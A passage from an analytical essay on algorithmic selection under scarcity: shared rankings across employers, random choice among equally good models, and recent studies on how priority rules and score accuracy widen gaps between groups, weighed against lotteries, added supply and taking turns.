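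An applicant rejected by one employer for wearing the wrong shoelaces can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the same program, its quirks affect the applicant everywhere. Breaking up the company that sells the program may not solve this, because rival companies often train their programs on the same data. Creel and Hellman note that one common kind of medical program was trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. They also describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which the scanners used in ambulances stamped on their images. Any program trained on those images might learn the same mistake.

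Because exclusion from most jobs or loans does serious harm, Creel and Hellman hold that it needs a justification. An arbitrary program has none, while an accurate one has some justification because it helps employers reach their aims. Creel and Hellman think even that may not suffice if the exclusion is wide enough. How wrong the exclusion is depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how important the good is.

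On Broome's theory, an employer who picks the top scores overrides the claims of people just below the cutoff, whatever other employers do. For Creel and Hellman, that employer does nothing wrong until many others reject the same people. On their view, any reason to randomise depends on what other employers do, and each employer can say that the exclusion isn't its doing.

Even if four of the five employers in the example keep the shared ranking, one employer switching to an equal lottery reduces the share of people with no interview from 75 to 56 percent. The first employer to switch reduces this share the most, but it alone has the disadvantage of interviewing weaker candidates.

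Creel and Hellman prefer choosing at random between good models, which sacrifices less accuracy. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One good model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If an employer picks one of the two models at random for each decision, Juan and Alice both have a chance, and a good model has still chosen everyone selected. The argument applies equally if the models are worse than the employer believes, because the random choice keeps their mistakes from always falling on the same people.

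Choosing at random among equally good models works only if the models disagree. In the hospital simulations of *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and colleagues found that two such models treated a patient the same way 92 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the setting. Two selections drawn at random from all those with the same precision would have agreed only 69 to 80 percent of the time. Models trained on one hospital's records share the flaws in those records. All the good models gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick white patients, and choosing among the models at random does not correct that.

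### What ranking does when goods are scarce

Three recent studies measure how priority rules affect groups of people. None tests a lottery as a policy, but all three bear on the case for one.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules mathematically. Under strict priority, an agency serves everybody in the first category before anybody in the second, and people in the category where the places run out have equal chances. Under weighted priority, each category gets a fixed share of the places. The paper illustrates the rules with counts of people in a large North American city's shelters in October 2024, supposing that the city houses families before single adults. Refugees there are more often in families than other people are. With places for 468 people, 5 percent of the total, strict priority would house 5.5 percent of refugees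 and 4.4 percent of others, giving refugees a relative advantage of 26 percent. Reserving 70 percent of the places for families and 30 percent for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13 percent.

Moon and Guha stress that the gap looks trivial in percentage points but much larger to a person who compares chances. If families have stronger claims, though, a group with more families should do better, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone was treated unfairly.

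The weighted rule is a poor guide to weighted lotteries because a person's odds depend on the size of their category as well as its weight. Suppose 700 people in families compete for 70 places and 200 single adults compete for 30. Each person in a family then has a 10 percent chance and each single adult has a 15 percent chance, although the rule was meant to favour families. Moon and Guha examined a single round and left lotteries and queues for others to study.

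In a second paper, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that more accurate rankings make gaps between groups larger. They write a person's score as

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where Z is the person's true risk, ε is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of the score. Two groups have risks that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages that differ by Δ. If the agency helps everyone with a score above *t*, the ratio of the two groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to exp(*t*ρΔ) when *t* is high. Scarcity raises *t*, and a better program raises ρ. The two multiply each other because, far out on a bell curve, a small shift in the average makes a large relative difference to how many people lie beyond the cutoff.

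They checked this on 20,000 simulated people, on 583 families known to a Toronto child welfare agency, and on US breast cancer records. They used a language model to judge, from 37,201 case notes, how far each family had strayed from its agreed goals. The table shows who would get help if there were places for one person or family in twenty.

| Setting | Group with higher average score | Other group |
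|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Child welfare, inner against outer Toronto | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Breast cancer, Black against white patients | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The Toronto figures come from only about 29 selected families. In all three settings, adding noise to the scores shrank the gap. This comes close to testing a lottery, since ranking people by a score plus fresh noise is a lottery in which people with higher scores have better odds. But Moon and colleagues used the noise to test how sensitive the results were, and did not propose it as a rule or work out what would be lost by using it.

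Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.2 in their simulation would give the two groups estimated chances of about 5.5 and 4.5 percent, nearly closing the gap. However, the average risk of the people selected would fall from about 2.7 to 1.0, on a scale where the population averages 0.55, so most of the help would go to people who need it little more than anyone else.

The larger gap is not always a fault, either. In the cancer example, Black patients have a higher predicted risk of dying within five years, so an accurate ranking gives more of them priority. Moon and colleagues define the disadvantaged group as the one with lower scores, and acknowledge that this can run counter to historical disadvantage. If the score measures need correctly, Broome would want the needier group to do better, though he would still want people with slightly less need to have some chance. The trap is a concern mainly where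 the difference in scores reflects something other than claims.

Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, model two identical groups competing for college places over generations. Each person is either a "high" or a "low" type. The college admits high types first and treats the groups alike. Graduates become high types with probability *p*. Anyone not admitted has a much smaller chance of staying a high type and no chance of becoming one. The next generation starts with the resulting mix of types.

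On average the groups end up equal, but chance keeps creating gaps between them, especially when the groups are small. With 100 people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged about half the maximum possible. Such gaps fade slowly if college is very effective. With places for 30 percent of people, the model's equations imply that a small gap halves in about five generations when *p* is 0.9 and in about 48 when *p* is 0.99.

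Pokharel and colleagues then gave people who missed college a small bonus if their group was ahead, as when successful people help others in their group find jobs. This made the gap permanent. With *p* at 0.9 and places for 30 percent, adding 15 percentage points to the leading group's chances was enough to exclude the other group from college for good. In a richer simulation with 1,000 people, a modest bonus gave the leading group about 60 percent of the places in the long run, and a larger bonus often gave it more than 70 percent.

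The college in these models always ranks applicants. An equal lottery would break the cycle, because a group's past success would no longer affect its admissions. With the 15-point bonus, high types would make up about 37 percent of the leading group and 27 percent of the other, instead of 60 percent and none. But the model favours lotteries because it assumes that college helps low and high types equally, so admitting people at random does not reduce the total benefit. Whether a lottery is worth using depends largely on whether the real programme also helps both types equally.

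### Remedies that don't rely on chance

Pokharel and colleagues found that more places reduced the gaps in the long run but did not remove them. More supply is the only remedy that lets more people have the good, but it can be expensive. The five employers sharing one ranking would have to interview 76 percent of applicants, about three times as many as before, to leave 24 percent without an interview. Moon and colleagues recommend considering more supply alongside weighted lotteries and broad priority bands with a draw inside each band.

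Varied criteria would answer Vredenburgh's complaint about standardised criteria without lotteries. However, two rankings that measure the same claims accurately must largely agree. Employers can differ widely in whom they choose only if their jobs call for different things or some of their rankings are poor. Varied criteria therefore suit hiring better than kidney allocation, where every hospital is trying to measure much the same need.

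An organisation that controls the whole series can also let people take turns. Suppose a training programme has places each year for a quarter of its applicants, who all have equal claims. With a new equal lottery every year, 32 percent would still be waiting after four years. If the programme drew lots once to set the order, everybody would have a place by then. Repetition makes the good divisible, so a draw is needed only to decide who goes first. Taking turns fails when people can't wait or when new applicants with stronger claims keep arriving, as happens with kidneys. Separate employers could take this approach only by telling one another whom they had turned down.
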